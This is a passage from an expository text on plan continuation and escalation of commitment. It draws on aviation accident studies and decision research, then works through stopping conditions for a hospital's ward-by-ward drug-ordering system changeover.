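The most serious evidence from outside the laboratory comes from flying. Accident researchers use the term "plan continuation" for a crew keeping to its original plan, usually to land, although conditions have changed enough to require a different one. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had contributed. It found poor tactical decisions in about two thirds of them. Judith Orasanu and her co-workers at NASA found that, in about three quarters of those decisions, the crew had continued with the original plan despite signs that it should change.

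These figures describe flights that crashed. Investigators knew how each flight had ended when they judged which signs the crew should have heeded, so outcome bias may have made their judgments harsher. The reviews also leave out the many crews that pressed on and landed safely. In the 1990s, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tracked aircraft arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth in stormy weather and found that pilots flew into the thunderstorm in about two thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters. Without data on the safe landings, we can't tell from the accident reports how much pressing on raises the risk.

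Airlines use stopping conditions to deal with this. If the aircraft is not at the right speed, height and rate of descent by a fixed point, typically 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, the crew must break off the landing and go round again. The rule specifies the limits, where they apply and who is responsible, and crews practise the manoeuvre. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews broke off only about 3 per cent of the landings that failed these tests. Many pilots evidently thought they could still land safely, and they were nearly always right. A rule may do little if people can break it without explaining themselves and think it too strict.

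### How to start a plan that can be stopped

The following four steps answer these problems. The evidence for them is mostly indirect.

1. Split off a first step that can be undone.
2. Write down the conditions for stopping, each with a number, a date and the name of the person who will act on it.
3. Have someone who did not write the plan check whether a condition has been met.
4. Keep the second-best plan ready to use.

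People don't always prefer a first step that leaves other options open. In another of the restaurant experiments, students reached a crossroads where one path could still lead to either restaurant and an equally short path led to only one. They tended to take the second path. Planners have to keep their options open on purpose, which includes reading the contract. If the hospital must pay for all 20 wards whatever happens on the first two, it can't really undo the first step.

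The best direct evidence concerns setting conditions for stopping. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways of reducing escalation among people who had put marketing money into a product that then did badly. People put in less additional money if they had set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course. It also helped to tell them that a bad result would not reflect on their ability, and to judge them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. This was a laboratory exercise with imaginary money, so it shows which methods are promising but not how well they work on a hospital board.

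Setting limits can also make people stop too soon. Chip Heath reported in 1995 that people who had set a budget for a project tended to quit when they reached it, even when spending more would have paid off. A stopping condition should therefore depend on whether the plan will still work, not on how much it has used up. "Stop if we have spent $3 million" is a poor condition for a project that needs only $200,000 more to finish.

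The person who checks the conditions should not be the person who proposed the plan, since people are slower to abandon a choice they are responsible for. The checker should look at the figures in private before presenting them, because an audience seemed to strengthen commitment in the restaurant game. The landing figures also suggest that anyone who wants to go on after the project has met a stopping condition should have to explain why in writing and get the agreement of somebody outside the project.

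By the time people need another plan, they will have spent weeks paying attention only to the current one, and the alternatives will be out of date. In the fourth step, one person can keep the second-best plan usable by checking every few weeks that its price, staff and dates still hold.

### The hospital's trial

The hospital can switch two wards first and run them for four weeks before switching the other eighteen. The trial costs $0.15 million, including the extra weeks of the pharmacy technician's time. The committee expects it to reveal two thirds of the faults that would otherwise become serious failures, while those faults can still do little damage. Without the trial, the expected loss from such failures is $0.30 million, so the trial would save an expected $0.20 million. The net saving of $0.05 million lowers the expected total for the ward-by-ward plan from $5.26 million to $5.21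 million.

This gain is small, and the trial is worthwhile only if it catches more than half of the serious failures. The committee estimated a 6 per cent chance of serious failure, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. At 2 per cent the trial would lose the hospital about $0.08 million, and at 20 per cent it would save about $0.52 million. The trial therefore works like insurance in case the committee has underestimated the risk.

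If the hospital picks its two best-staffed wards, the trial will probably go well and reveal little. The hospital should instead use ordinary wards that send patients to each other and to wards still on the old system, since the pre-mortem found the worst danger in those transfers.

Suppose the old supplier's support ends on 31 January. The two trial wards switch from that supplier on 13 September, and the trial ends on 11 October. The other wards then switch at a rate of five every three weeks, which would finish the work at the end of December, about five weeks before support ends. The board approves two stopping conditions before the trial begins.

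| | Drug orders go wrong | The work runs late |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Nine or more orders lost or given twice on the two trial wards | Nine or fewer wards on the new system |
| Date | 11 October | 6 December |
| Who acts | The medical director, using the chief pharmacist's count | The finance director |
| What happens | No third ward switches, and the committee meets within the week | The hospital buys the extension that day |

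The first condition's threshold of nine lost or duplicated orders is based on the old system's record. The two wards each place 150 drug orders a day, or 8,400 in total over four weeks. Suppose the chief pharmacist finds that the old system loses or duplicates about four in that many. If the new system were just as good, the count would reach nine or more about 2 times in 100, so the condition would rarely stop a sound plan. If the new system made three times as many errors, the count would reach nine about 85 times in 100, but if it made twice as many, that would happen only about 41 times in 100. The medical director should therefore treat a count of seven or eight as a reason to extend the trial by two weeks, which the schedule allows.

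The second condition sets 6 December as the last date for buying the extension, because the old supplier wants eight weeks' notice. Buying now would spend $1.2 million on something the hospital may not need, and by December the committee will know how fast the wards are really moving. The committee should get the supplier to put the price in writing and hold it until that date.

If everything goes to plan, 15 wards will be on the new system by 6 December. If only nine are, the project will have moved seven wards in the eight weeks since the trial. At that pace, the other eleven would take more than twelve weeks, and the hospital would finish between four and five weeks after support ends. The committee earlier put the cost of two months without security updates at $4 million, or about $0.46 million a week, so the delay would cost about $2.1 million, more than the extension. With ten wards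 moved, the hospital would be about two weeks late and lose $0.9 million, less than the extension costs. The weekly loss doesn't shrink as wards move over, because the old system stays running and open to attack until the last ward leaves it.

The board gives the power to halt the plan to the medical director, who took no part in choosing it. The finance director helped choose it, so the second condition requires no judgment from him. He counts the wards on 6 December, and the count determines whether he places the order.

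The runner-up, the four-week parallel run, would work well if the trial wards lose orders when patients move between the two systems. Running both systems everywhere removes the cause, and the hospital could still finish by 31 January if it began by 3 January. The head of nursing keeps a draft rota for those weeks and checks monthly that the agency can still supply the staff. But if the new system loses orders even when patients don't move, the parallel run would only spread the fault to 20 wards. In that case, the two trial wards go back to the old system, the hospital buys the extension, and the supplier has to find the fault before any ward tries the new system again.
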